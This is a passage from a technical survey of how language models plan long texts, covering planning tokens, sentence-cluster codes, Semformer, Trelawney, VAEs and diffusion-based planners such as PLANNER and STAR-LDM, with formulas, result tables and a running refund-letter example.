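These examples still came from another model, and a model that imitates them will tend to copy their habits. Reinforcement learning avoids the need for examples. The model writes many texts, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the model writes a plan z before the text x, training increases the expected reward

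$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid c),\; x \sim p(x \mid z, c)}\,[R(x)]$$

where R(x) is the reward for the finished text. Nobody has to supply a correct plan. A plan that tends to lead to better text becomes more likely, even if no human writer would have used it.

*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) applies this method to very long texts, with rewards for length, writing quality and formatting. During training, a prompt makes the model write out reasoning steps, which the researchers found improved planning and coherence. In benchmarks and human evaluations, the model significantly outperformed both leading reasoning models of the time and models trained on long examples. None of the rewards is for following the plan, so a model trained this way could write a careful outline and then depart from it, as long as the text scored well. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) is related work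 on learned reasoning for stories.

### Plans fixed too early

Point 3 of the refund letter's outline is to request a reply by 31 March. Suppose that while drafting the second paragraph, the model looks up the shop's terms and finds that customers must claim refunds within ten days of delivery. The lamp arrived on 17 March, so the deadline is 27 March, and a reply on 31 March could come too late. A person would go back and change point 3, but a system that fixed its outline at the start would still write "by 31 March".

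The two approaches differ in what each part of the plan depends on. Let $z_k$ be the plan for section k and $x_k$ its text. If the whole plan comes first, the probability of plan and text is

$$p(z, x \mid c) = p(z \mid c) \prod_k p(x_k \mid z, x_{<k}, c)$$

and if the system plans as it goes, it is

$$p(z, x \mid c) = \prod_k p(z_k \mid z_{<k}, x_{<k}, c)\; p(x_k \mid z_{\le k}, x_{<k}, c)$$

In the second formula, the system can plan each section using everything written so far, including the discovery about the deadline. But when it writes section 1, it has no plan for section 3.

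Planning everything first worked better for short texts. Yao and colleagues also built a version of Plan-and-Write that chose each keyword just before writing its sentence. Crowdworkers preferred the stories with a complete storyline by 50% to 30%, and found them more coherent by a similar margin. FROST's summaries were also better when the model listed all the names at the start than when it listed them sentence by sentence. In the blueprint experiments, planning during writing worked better on TV episodes, the task with the most facts to plan, although the limit on output length put the complete plan at a disadvantage. These texts were all too short for a model to learn much during writing that it didn't know at the start.

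Newer systems are designed to plan the whole text without fixing the plan before writing starts. *Beyond Outlining* (2025) treats planning and writing as one process. Its system breaks a writing task into subtasks, labels each by type, and breaks them down further when needed. A scheduler chooses each step based on the current state of the work, so the system can postpone some planning until it has the results of earlier steps. According to the paper, the system produced better stories and reports than earlier systems, and removing either the repeated subdivision or the labels reduced the gains.

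*R2-Write* (2026) trains a model on reasoning that includes reflection and revision, with additional rewards for the quality of the reasoning process. The model scored well above both LongWriter and LongWriter-Zero on a general writing benchmark, and the training also helped with research reports and expert translation. Translation requires little outlining because the source text already fixes the content and its order, so at least part of the benefit probably comes from better checking and rewording rather than better plans.

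## Planning tokens and sentence codes

A written outline can take dozens of tokens for each paragraph. Some designs shrink the plan for a reasoning step or sentence to a code, which the system chooses from a fixed list just before writing that step or sentence. A program can derive codes from almost any text by grouping its sentences and numbering the groups. A code holds so little information that the realizer also needs the earlier text, and the plan is therefore not a bottleneck.

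### Codes for reasoning steps

In *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens* (2023), Wang, Caccia and colleagues trained language models to write planning tokens, which are new tokens added to the model's vocabulary, before each step of a solution. They tested the models on mathematics problems and one set of general-knowledge questions, not on essays or stories.

Before training, a program splits the solution to each math problem into steps and gives every step a code. In one problem, a woman gives each of her 20 chickens three cups of feed a day. The flock has had 15 cups in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, and the reader must work out how much to give in the evening. One solution is to add 15 and 25, multiply 20 by 3, and subtract 40 from 60. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the codes.

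The simplest method is to label each step with its arithmetic operation, so three steps that add, multiply and subtract get a plus, a times and a minus token. Anyone can read these codes, but they can give different labels to steps that do the same thing (doubling a number can be an addition or a multiplication), and they don't work for problems without arithmetic.

The other two methods start from a vector for each step. A language model processes the whole solved problem, and its last-layer hidden states are averaged over the step's tokens. K-means clustering then divides the vectors into a chosen number of groups, assigning each vector to the group with the nearest centre. The group's number becomes the step's code.

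A quantized autoencoder, SQ-VAE, can learn more complicated groupings. Its encoder gives each code a score for the step, and a softmax turns the scores into weights q that add up to 1. The decoder learns to reconstruct the step's vector from Φq, the average of the learned code vectors Φ weighted by q. After training, the code with the highest score becomes the plan.

The language model trains on each problem followed by the first code, the first step, the second code and so on. Given a new problem, it writes both the codes and the steps. In the main experiments, each code was six tokens long. The only added parameters were the embeddings of the new tokens, less than 0.001% of the model.

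The table gives the percentage of correct answers on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), algebra-style problems (AQuA) and questions that require several facts (StrategyQA). "Identical tokens" is a control that puts the same tokens before every step.

| Model | Codes | GSM8K | MATH | AQuA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) | None | 12.5 | 1.3 | 27.2 | – |
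| | Identical tokens | 15.4 | 2.0 | 35.4 | – |
| | Arithmetic | 15.0 | 2.3 | 33.1 | – |
| | K-means | 14.5 | 2.7 | 36.5 | – |
| | SQ-VAE | 15.8 | 3.3 | 34.3 | – |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | None | 38.2 | 6.5 | 36.6 | 58.4 |
| | Identical tokens | 38.5 | 6.7 | 37.8 | 59.1 |
| | Arithmetic | 39.5 | 5.6 | 38.2 | – |
| | K-means | 39.1 | 6.7 | 40.5 | 62.2 |
| | SQ-VAE | 40.0 | 7.0 | 41.3 | 62.8 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | None | 44.6 | 7.2 | 41.3 | 69.5 |
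| | Identical tokens | 47.9 | 7.9 | 42.5 | 70.3 |
| | Arithmetic | 41.9 | 4.6 | 35.8 | – |
| | K-means | 49.6 | 8.4 | 44.1 | 71.5 |
| | SQ-VAE | 50.6 | 8.5 | 43.9 | 72.4 |

SQ-VAE had the best average for every model. The arithmetic codes, the only ones a person could read directly, made the largest model perform worse than it did without codes.

### Separating content from computation

Extra tokens can help even when they carry no plan. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so six tokens before a step give it six more positions at which to compute hidden states that later tokens can use. Researchers test for this with pause or filler tokens, which are the same every time. If A is accuracy, the total gain splits into two parts:

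$$A_{\text{codes}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{identical}} - A_{\text{none}}) + (A_{\text{codes}} - A_{\text{identical}})$$

Part of SQ-VAE's gain comes from having more tokens, and the rest comes from having different codes for different steps. Averaged over the datasets in the table, identical tokens account for 3.9 of the 4.1-point gain on Phi-1.5, 0.6 of 2.9 points on the smaller Llama 2 and 1.5 of 3.2 on the larger one. So almost all of the gain on Phi-1.5, the smallest model, came without any plan, while at least half of the gain on the Llama models seems to depend on the codes.

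Even the first part may not be purely computation, because identical tokens also mark where a step begins. When Wang and colleagues placed pause tokens only once, after the question, in the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell slightly on three of the four datasets.

The second part may be smaller than the table suggests. The table lists 40.0% for SQ-VAE on GSM8K with the smaller Llama 2, supposedly with six tokens per code. But when Wang and colleagues varied the number of tokens, they got 40.0% with two and 38.8% with six. The advantage over identical tokens would be 0.3 points with six tokens, versus 2.1 with two.

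Two further results suggest that the models use the codes. On average, later tokens attended more to SQ-VAE codes (0.0070) than to ordinary words (0.0043), and much less to identical tokens (0.0009). Codes also helped most on problems with long solutions, where a plan should matter more. Neither result shows what changing a code partway through a solution would do.

### Clustered writing actions

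Cornille, Moens and Mai (2024), in *Learning to Plan for Language Modeling from Unlabeled Data*, applied the same idea to general prose. Their codes, called writing actions, each stand for a cluster of similar sentences, and a separate network predicts them. The method has three stages:

1. A ready-made encoder turns every sentence in about 285,000 Wikipedia articles into a sentence embedding. K-means sorts the embeddings into 1,024 clusters, and each sentence's cluster is its action.
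2. The planner, a small transformer, takes the embeddings of the sentences so far and learns to predict the action of the next one.
3. An adapter adds a vector for the predicted action to the hidden states in the language model's last few layers. The language model then trains on next-token prediction with this vector present.

In the refund letter, "I would like a full refund of the £40 I paid" might belong to a cluster of requests for money. The planner would try to predict that cluster, which serves as the action, from the sentences about the late lamp. The action would make words like "refund" more likely, but the £40 would have to come from the earlier text. K-means fixes the list of actions before the language model trains on them, whereas some other models learn their codebook during pretraining.

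Cornille and colleagues measured perplexity on articles that were not in the training set, with OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and the more capable OLMo 1B:

| Action given to the model | GPT-2 Small | OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None, no fine-tuning | 32.89 | 13.08 |
| The same action every time | 26.69 | 11.81 |
| Predicted action | 25.55 | 11.46 |
| True action | 23.92 | 10.99 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on Wikipedia, an effect isolated by using a fixed action. Predicted actions lowered perplexity by a further 1.14 points for GPT-2 and 0.35 for OLMo, about two-fifths of the gain from true actions. But no planner could match the true actions exactly, because they come from the sentence the model is about to predict and so reveal something about it. The planner picked the true action 24.7% of the time.

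Using a fixed action as the baseline controls for the adapter and the fine-tuning, but not for the planner. The planner includes a sentence encoder with 110 million parameters, nearly as many as GPT-2 Small. Some of the gain may therefore come from having a second network process the context, regardless of the form of its output.

A model trained on predicted actions also learns that they are often wrong, so it follows the plan less closely. Its sentences fell into the planned cluster only about 20% of the time, compared with 40% for a version trained on true actions. When it had to rely on the planner, the version trained on true actions had slightly worse perplexity than the fixed-action control (26.94 for GPT-2), but its articles had a more typical structure. Cornille and colleagues measured this by training a simple model on the order of actions in real articles and using it to score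 the generated ones. The perplexity of the action sequences was 353 with a fixed action, 206 after training on predicted actions and 92 after training on true ones.

Many of the largest clusters match standard parts of a Wikipedia article, such as a person's birthplace, education or career. Others match a topic, such as Italian people and places. Deciding what a code means is also difficult.

Cornille and colleagues also rebuilt the method of Wang and colleagues, in which the language model predicts its own codes, and trained it on the same Wikipedia data. When all the language model's weights were trainable, the external planner gave a perplexity 0.81 points lower than this method. The comparison somewhat favours the external planner, because the language model that predicts its own codes learned from true codes but then had to rely on its predictions.

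Two follow-up papers change the planner. In *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling* (2024), the planner predicts several actions ahead, and the language model receives several sampled sequences of these actions. In *End-to-end Planner Training for Language Modeling* (2024), the planner first learns to predict actions and is then trained together with the language model.

### Predicting a code for the whole answer

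Planning tokens can also hold a continuous plan. *Semformer* (Yin, Ding and colleagues, 2024) places a few planning tokens between the prompt and the answer. The tokens are always the same, but the model is trained to compute hidden states at their positions that predict a compressed version of the answer.

An autoencoder provides the target during training. Its encoder compresses the true answer into k short vectors $z_1, \dots, z_k$, one for each planning token, and its decoder learns to reconstruct the answer from them. The language model learns to predict the same vectors from the prompt alone. If $h_i$ is its hidden state at planning token i and f is a linear function, the training loss is

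$$L = L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert z_i - f(h_i) \rVert^2$$

The first term is ordinary next-token prediction on the prompt and answer, and α sets the weight of the plan. The autoencoder is not needed after training. The model can use both the prompt and the planning tokens when it writes the answer.

Yin and colleagues tested this on a graph puzzle. Several separate paths lead out from a central node, and the model gets a shuffled list of all the connections. It must write the path from the centre to a given end node. Ordinary training does badly because the model is always given the correct earlier nodes. Once it has the first node after the centre, it can find every later node by looking up the next connection. Only the first choice requires looking ahead, and training on the easy later steps does little to help the model learn it.

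The table gives the percentage of complete paths that GPT-2 Large got right. The "bag of words" version uses its planning tokens to predict which nodes are in the answer, but not their order.

| Training | 2 paths of 20 nodes | 10 paths of 20 nodes | 20 paths of 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.2 | 10.1 | 4.8 |
| Pause tokens | 49.9 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| Bag of words | 100.0 | 85.3 | 99.9 |
| Semformer | 99.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

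With pause tokens, the model still guessed the first node, so extra computation alone did not help in this puzzle. The tokens had to be trained to predict something about the answer, and that target had to be a good summary. When Yin and colleagues used the language model itself, rather than an autoencoder, to produce the target vectors, accuracy fell back to chance.

The skill did not extend far beyond the training puzzles. A model trained on graphs with 20 paths solved 60.2% of those with 21 paths and 2.8% of those with 25. Training on 10 paths of 40 nodes failed completely.

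Results on ordinary text were much less clear. Yin and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models on web pages. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 37.5 for the ordinary model, 35.9 with pause tokens and 35.6 with Semformer, so pause tokens gave most of the improvement. Semformer had a larger advantage on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word from its wider context. Its perplexity there was 38.8, compared with 42.5 for the ordinary model and 43.3 with pause tokens.

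But Semformer kept nearly all of these gains when Yin and colleagues removed the planning tokens at test time (35.6 on Wikipedia and 39.5 on LAMBADA). On these tests, learning to predict what comes later seems to have improved the model's hidden states, and the model hardly needed the plan while processing the text. Separating these two effects requires a test with the plan removed, because a pause-token control can't distinguish them.

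### Copying the future into the training text

*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changes only the training data. Its method, Trelawney, copies a piece of text from later in a document and inserts it at an earlier point between two special markers, leaving the original text otherwise unchanged. About half the training examples have such an insertion. For stories, the insertion has the form "I want the third sentence from here to be...", followed by the copied sentence.

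In the refund letter, the request for £40 could appear between markers after the sentence about the late delivery. The model would learn to write this goal first and then the sentences leading up to it. Unlike a numbered code, the goal is readable text, and users can supply their own goal.

The trained model can write normally, write its own goal first, or receive a goal from the user. The table compares these options for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The first two rows use the same kind of graph puzzle as Semformer. In the last row, the model works through an algorithm that finds groups of nodes that can all reach one another. All Trelawney results come from the version that copies randomly chosen pieces.

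| Task | Ordinary training | Trelawney, no goal | Own goal | Goal supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 paths of 10 nodes | 50% | 50% | 91% | 91% |
| Groups in a graph of size 15 | 27% | 48% | 51% | 54% |

On the short paths, a model trained with goals succeeded without writing one. Most of the gain on the group-finding task also remained when the model wrote no goal. Extra computation during writing can't explain these gains, because the model produces no extra tokens when it leaves out the goal. On the longer paths, the model succeeded only when a goal was present. Thankaraj and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model solved the longer paths even without a goal, so the written plan may matter less as models grow.

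The story results are weaker. As judge, GPT-4 preferred Trelawney's stories 76.5% of the time when Trelawney was given a goal and the ordinary model had the goal only through examples in its prompt. This shows that users can steer Trelawney, but not that it plans better by itself. When both models wrote without goals, GPT-4 preferred Trelawney's stories only 40.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 36.2% to 44.5%). Thankaraj and colleagues attribute this to the endings and conclude that the method does not harm ordinary writing, but GPT-4 clearly favoured the ordinary model's stories.

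### Successors

Several newer designs use tokens that stand for something other than a word. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), describes Token Assorted, which replaces parts of a written chain of reasoning with codes from a codebook. These codes shorten the reasoning, whereas a planning token is added to the step it describes. The survey also covers Latent Token, which inserts learned tokens that have no readable meaning, and can do so at any point in the text.

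In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) return to predicting the answer in advance. Before writing a token, their model feeds its hidden states back in as input for a set number of rounds. Each round adds a latent token. Training makes the first latent token predict the next word or symbol, the second the one after that, and so on. The latent tokens can all use information from one another, so a guess about a later symbol can change the guess about the next one. For a Sudoku puzzle, the latent tokens cover the entire solution.

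Small two-layer models trained this way solved 35.5% of full-size Sudoku puzzles, compared with 12.5% for both ordinary training and training with the same number of pause tokens. On 4×4 puzzles, they solved 93.5%, compared with 78.0% for ordinary training and 86.0% with pause tokens. Pause tokens are not a complete control, because the model processes them all at once but processes latent tokens one after another. Noci and colleagues therefore tested a version with the same rounds of computation but a training target only for the last latent token. It beat ordinary training but not the full method, so both the computation and the predicted content helped. An ordinary 32-layer model solved only 80.0% of the 4×4 puzzles, so adding layers did not produce the same gain.

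The method did not carry over well to existing language models. Noci and colleagues added it to Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 billion) during fine-tuning. Results on mathematics and logic benchmarks were mixed and overall about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. The models seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead.

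## Latent variables and diffusion for whole paragraphs

A vector can hold far more information than a code from a fixed list, so several groups have built systems that plan a sentence or paragraph as one or more vectors. The planner must then generate a new vector instead of choosing from a list, and the vector must fit the context and be one that a decoder can turn into good text. Researchers first tried this with variational autoencoders and later with diffusion models.

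### Variational autoencoders

An ordinary autoencoder is not enough for planning, because a planner whose vector is slightly off could land on a point that does not stand for any English sentence. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) decoded points between the vectors of two sentences, "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal". Many of those points did not produce an English sentence, including one that decoded to "horses are to buy any groceries".

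A variational autoencoder (VAE) fills these gaps by making the encoder less exact. For each text x, the encoder outputs a probability distribution q(z | x), usually a normal distribution, and the decoder has to reconstruct the text from a random draw z. Training also pulls these distributions towards a fixed one, the prior p(z), which is usually a standard normal distribution. The objective to maximize is

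$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \;\le\; \log p(x)$$

The first term, reconstruction, is high when the decoder gives the original text a high probability. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this text is from the prior. The first term minus the second can't exceed the log-probability of the text, so raising this difference raises a lower bound on how well the model predicts text. After training, a program can draw a vector from the prior and decode it into a new sentence.

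### Posterior collapse

In posterior collapse, the approximate posterior q(z | x) becomes equal to the prior for every text. The vector z is then pure noise, and the decoder generates text as it would without a plan. Bowman and colleagues found that nearly all their training runs collapsed unless they took steps to prevent it.

To see why, suppose half the letters in the training data ask for a refund and half ask for a replacement. If z specifies which, the decoder's loss at the deciding word falls by log 2 ≈ 0.69 on average. But encoding the difference in z adds at least 0.69 to the divergence, so z cannot reduce the total loss for a decoder that sees the earlier words and has learned the 50:50 odds. Early VAEs for images avoided the problem because their decoders predicted each pixel separately and needed z to coordinate the pixels.

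According to *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019), the encoder falls behind the rapidly changing decoder early in training. This lag makes collapse more likely because it pushes the model towards ignoring z before z becomes informative.

The usual remedies make z cheaper to use or the decoder more dependent on it:

- KL annealing multiplies the divergence by a weight that starts near 0 and rises to 1. A cyclic version, which *A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text* (2019) describes, raises and lowers the weight repeatedly.
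- Free bits replace the divergence of each part of z with max(KL, λ). Training then gains nothing by pushing a part's divergence below λ, so each part can carry that much information at no extra cost.
- Word dropout hides some of the previous words from the decoder during training.
- A bag-of-words loss trains the model to predict from z which words the text contains, in any order. *Implicit Deep Latent Variable Models for Text Generation* (2019) lists it alongside weaker decoder networks.
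- Extra encoder updates, the remedy in *Lagging Inference Networks*, let the encoder catch up before each change to the decoder.

Annealing and word dropout together prevented complete collapse in Bowman and colleagues' model, but the plan still held very little information. On a standard collection of newspaper text, the average negative log-probability (lower is better) was 101 for the VAE and 100 for an ordinary model. The comparison slightly disadvantages the VAE because its figure is an upper limit on the true value. The divergence made up 2 of the 101, so z carried at most about 3 bits, less than one entry from a codebook of 512 can carry.

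When the decoder received none of the previous words, the divergence rose to 15 and the VAE clearly beat an ordinary model under the same restriction (125 against 135). Both did far worse than a normal decoder, which receives the previous words.

### How diffusion generates a vector

A VAE needs its vectors to fit a simple prior so that a program can sample new ones. A diffusion model can instead learn how the encoder's vectors are distributed, which reduces the need to squeeze them into a fixed shape. For paragraphs, it works as follows:

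1. An encoder turns a real paragraph into a vector $z_0$.
2. A program mixes the vector with random noise ε, so that $z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, with $\alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$. At t = 0 the vector is almost clean, and at t = 1 it is almost pure noise.
3. A network receives the noisy vector, the noise level and the context c, and learns to predict the noise. Its loss is $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2$. Some versions predict the clean vector instead.
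4. To generate a plan for a new context, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes part of it, and the two steps repeat, often 30 to 50 times.

For example, suppose the vector for the paragraph requesting a refund begins 0.12, −0.87, 0.05 and the noise begins 1.0, 0.5, −0.4. With α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, the noisy vector begins 0.70, −0.40, −0.20. The network must use these numbers and the first paragraph of the letter to work out which part is noise.

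A network could also predict the plan in a single step, but training it to minimize squared error would teach it to predict the average of the possible plans. If the customer might ask for a refund or a replacement, the average of the two vectors may represent neither request. Diffusion moves gradually from a random starting point toward one of them, and a different starting point can lead to the other. Researchers at Meta have applied diffusion to sentence vectors from SONAR, their multilingual encoder.

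Most of these systems also strengthen the influence of the context through classifier-free guidance. The network estimates the noise with and without the context, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

With w = 1 this is the ordinary prediction, and larger values keep the plan closer to the context.

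### PLANNER

*PLANNER* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) combines a paragraph autoencoder with diffusion. The encoder, initialized from a pretrained BERT, compresses up to 512 tokens into 16 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The decoder, initialized from a medium-sized GPT-2, learns to reconstruct the text from those vectors.

To keep small errors in a generated plan from ruining the text, Zhang and colleagues replaced 30% of the encoder's input tokens with random ones on most datasets and trained the model to output the original text. They kept the divergence term from the VAE but gave it a weight of only 0.000005. *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) reports that a VAE with too small a weight behaves much like an ordinary autoencoder, so much of the latent space's smoothness probably came from the random replacements. When more tokens were replaced,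 points halfway between two paragraphs decoded to more fluent text, but reconstruction became less exact.

After training the autoencoder, Zhang and colleagues kept it fixed and trained a 533-million-parameter diffusion model to generate the 16 vectors. For text completion, this model receives the first two sentences of a passage through a separate encoder. The decoder receives only the vectors and always picks the most probable next token, so any variety in the output must come from the diffusion model.

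The plan in these vectors is closer to a compressed draft than to an outline, because it already contains most of the exact wording. The vectors contain 16,384 numbers for at most 512 tokens, and reconstructions of real texts several hundred words long scored between 77 and 87 out of 100 on BLEU.

The table compares completions of hotel reviews and general web text. The repetition score is based on repeated four-word sequences. Perplexity here measures how predictable the text is to another model, so the human figure is a better target than the lowest one.

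| System | Repetition, reviews | Repetition, web | Perplexity, reviews | Perplexity, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, searching for the most probable text | 86.6% | 79.5% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-2 Large, random sampling | 4.5% | 7.0% | 15.5 | 12.2 |
| Encoder-decoder without diffusion | 3.3% | 2.3% | 33.8 | 23.1 |
| PLANNER | 1.6% | 1.7% | 47.4 | 61.8 |
| Human text | 1.5% | 1.1% | 47.6 | 59.8 |

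PLANNER came close to human text on both measures. Given a prompt that contained three complaints about a "horrible hotel", GPT-2 repeated similar complaints, while PLANNER moved on to rude staff, a lost reservation and smelly hallways. In 300 comparisons of hotel reviews, judges preferred PLANNER to GPT-2 by 55% to 39% for informativeness and by 48% to 43% for relevance, but they preferred human reviews to PLANNER's.

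PLANNER was also larger than GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. PLANNER's diffusion model and decoder together have more than that, and it also needs a context encoder. The encoder-decoder row shows that a different architecture removed some of the repetition without diffusion. *Cosmos* (2025) raises a related objection, that PLANNER's strong decoder makes it hard to tell how well the diffusion model generates text by itself. The decoder may be correcting errors in the plans.

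Planning helped less with summaries, where the article largely determines the content. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, PLANNER scored 30.4 out of 100 for overlap with human summaries. A T5 model scored 30.2 with random sampling and 34.5 when it searched for the most probable summary.

PLANNER also made mistakes with names and numbers. Early denoising steps produced generic text, and most of the invented details appeared in the later steps, sometimes in place of correct ones. In the refund letter, both the diffusion process and the decoder would have to preserve the £40, because the decoder couldn't check it against the customer's instructions.

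Generating 256 hotel reviews took 378 seconds, 295 of them for diffusion. GPT-2 needed 338 seconds when the researchers grouped inputs of similar length.

### Time Control and the Brownian bridge

PLANNER generates one plan for a whole passage. Wang, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Language modeling via stochastic processes*, planned a document as a path with one small vector per sentence. Their method, Time Control, picks a start point $z_0$ and an end point $z_T$ and fills in the rest with a Brownian bridge, a random walk that must finish at a given place:

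$$p(z_t \mid z_0, z_T) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(\Big(1 - \frac{t}{T}\Big) z_0 + \frac{t}{T} z_T,\; \frac{t(T-t)}{T}\right)$$

The average position moves in a straight line from start to end, and the variance is largest in the middle. With T = 10, the variance is 0.9 at sentences 1 and 9 and 2.5 at sentence 5.

To make real documents follow such paths, Wang and colleagues trained an encoder on groups of three sentences that appear in order in the same document. Each group gets the score

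$$d = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left\lVert z_t - \Big(1 - \frac{t}{T}\Big) z_0 - \frac{t}{T} z_T \right\rVert^2$$

where σ² is the variance above. Training raises the score of the true middle sentence and lowers the scores of sentences from other documents. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 to write each sentence from its vector and all the earlier text, so the vectors are not a bottleneck.

For new documents, they drew the start and end points from distributions fitted to the first and last sentences of the training documents. A path between these points can represent how documents of one kind usually develop, but it doesn't include what a particular letter needs to ask for.

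After publication, Wang and colleagues discovered that their code had not used the path when generating text. It had given the decoder the starting vector again for every sentence. They corrected the paper and compared both methods on documents that the models had to continue past their natural length. The table shows the results for vectors of 32 numbers:

| Measure | GPT-2 | Planned path | Start vector repeated |
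|---|---|---|---|
| Error in section length, how-to articles | 10.6% | 13.3% | 10.3% |
| Error in turn length, restaurant conversations | 81.7% | 33.2% | 8.6% |
| Error in turn length, cinema conversations | 108.5% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
| Correct order, city articles | 47.4% | 36.9% | 52.1% |
| Correct order, how-to articles | 61.3% | 69.7% | 71.5% |
| Correct order, cinema conversations | 19.7% | 35.4% | 49.1% |
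| Correct order, recipes | 1.9% | 77.0% | 82.4% |

Repeating one vector gave a better average than the path in every row, although the ranges overlap in most rows. The path did slightly better in a few tests with smaller vectors. A repeated vector can't specify what each sentence should cover, so the gains over GPT-2 don't show that the path worked as a plan. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with the sentence vectors regularizes the decoder. Semformer similarly kept most of its gains on ordinary text without its planning tokens. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation from the original paper.

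The encoder did learn something about order. A simple classifier using its vectors could tell which of two sentences came first in a restaurant conversation 79% of the time, compared with 67% using GPT-2's hidden states. *Dialogue Planning via Brownian Bridge Stochastic Process for Goal-directed Proactive Dialogue* (2023) adapts the bridge to conversations with a set target. The bridge's end point encodes the target, and the model also predicts the number of steps needed to reach it.

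### Guiding an ordinary language model

*Diffusion Guided Language Modeling* (DGLM; Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues, 2024) gave the language model both the plan and the earlier text. DGLM uses a ready-made encoder, Sentence-T5, to represent a passage as a vector of 768 numbers. A diffusion model takes the vector for the text so far and generates one for the continuation. A small network turns this new vector into eight soft tokens (vectors that the language model processes like words), and the language model writes the continuation from these tokens and the earlier text.

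The encoder stays fixed, so it can't collapse as a VAE's encoder can, but the decoder could still ignore the plan. To prevent this, Lovelace and colleagues trained the decoder with the vector of the true continuation, which strongly helps it predict the words. They added varying amounts of noise to the vector and gave the decoder the noise level, so that it would rely less on noisy plans.

The noise level during generation also affects how closely the finished text matches the proposed vector. Their similarity was 36.7 with pure noise as the plan and 59.1 with a clean plan, on a scale where random pairs score about 0. The clean plan also made the text more varied but less predictable.

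DGLM's continuations were only 32 tokens long, and its results against GPT-2 Large were mixed. On a 100-point measure of similarity to human text, DGLM scored 84.0 to 86.6 on the web dataset C4, compared with 83.9 for GPT-2 Large. On OpenWebText, another web dataset, DGLM scored 78.6 to 84.5, compared with 88.2 for GPT-2 Large. DGLM was trained on C4, which may explain some of its advantage there.

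Its main purpose was control. Suppose the customer wants the refund letter to sound more positive. A linear classifier can learn to recognize positive sentiment y from Sentence-T5 vectors. At each denoising step, the program estimates the clean vector $\hat z_0$ and shifts the plan in the direction that makes the classifier more confident:

$$\nabla_{z_t} \log p(z_t \mid c) + s\,\nabla_{z_t} \log p(y \mid \hat z_0)$$

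The strength s sets the size of the shift, and the language model's weights do not change. In the experiments, DGLM reduced toxic language more than earlier methods that also left the weights unchanged, while keeping the text fluent and varied. DGLM plans once per continuation, so its running time fell from 7.4 times GPT-2's for 32 tokens to 1.7 times for 256 tokens.

### STAR-LDM

*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) merges the planner and the realizer into one model, STAR-LDM. After reading the prompt, the model pauses to refine a Sentence-T5 vector for the continuation over about 50 denoising steps, then writes the continuation guided by that vector. The language model itself, GPT-2 Large, helps with the denoising, so the planner can use every word of the prompt, not just a summary vector. Two small added networks translate between the vector and the language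 model and bring the total to 956 million trainable parameters. Training adds the diffusion loss to the ordinary next-token prediction loss.

The plan mostly affects content words. For a story beginning "I went to the carnival and", giving the decoder the vector of a continuation about winning a pet fish raised the probability of "ring toss", "gold fish" and the fish's name, "Flash". This vector came from the true continuation, so the test shows that the decoder can use a good plan but doesn't show whether the planner can produce one.

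Lovelace and colleagues compared STAR-LDM with ordinary models on multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two models closest to it in size:

| Benchmark | GPT-2 Large (0.77 billion) | Pythia (1 billion) | STAR-LDM (0.96 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 36.6 | 35.3 | 49.8 |
| Social IQA | 42.1 | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 34.2 | 32.4 | 41.3 |
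| ARC, easy | 46.6 | 49.1 | 55.0 |
| ARC, challenge | 25.1 | 27.0 | 31.4 |
| WinoGrande | 51.9 | 52.6 | 51.4 |
| Physical IQA | 69.2 | 69.2 | 66.1 |
| HellaSwag | 42.9 | 45.6 | 39.0 |
| Average | 43.6 | 44.2 | 47.6 |

The model generates no plan in these tests, so its higher average is not direct evidence of better planning. Sentence-T5 encodes each candidate answer as a vector, and STAR-LDM rates the answer by adding how well it can predict the answer's words given that vector to how plausible the vector is after the question. This sum is a version of the lower bound that VAEs use. The other models don't have a second pretrained encoder to help them compare answers. On HellaSwag, which asks how a passage continues, including the vector's plausibility lowered the score from 44.0 to 39.0.

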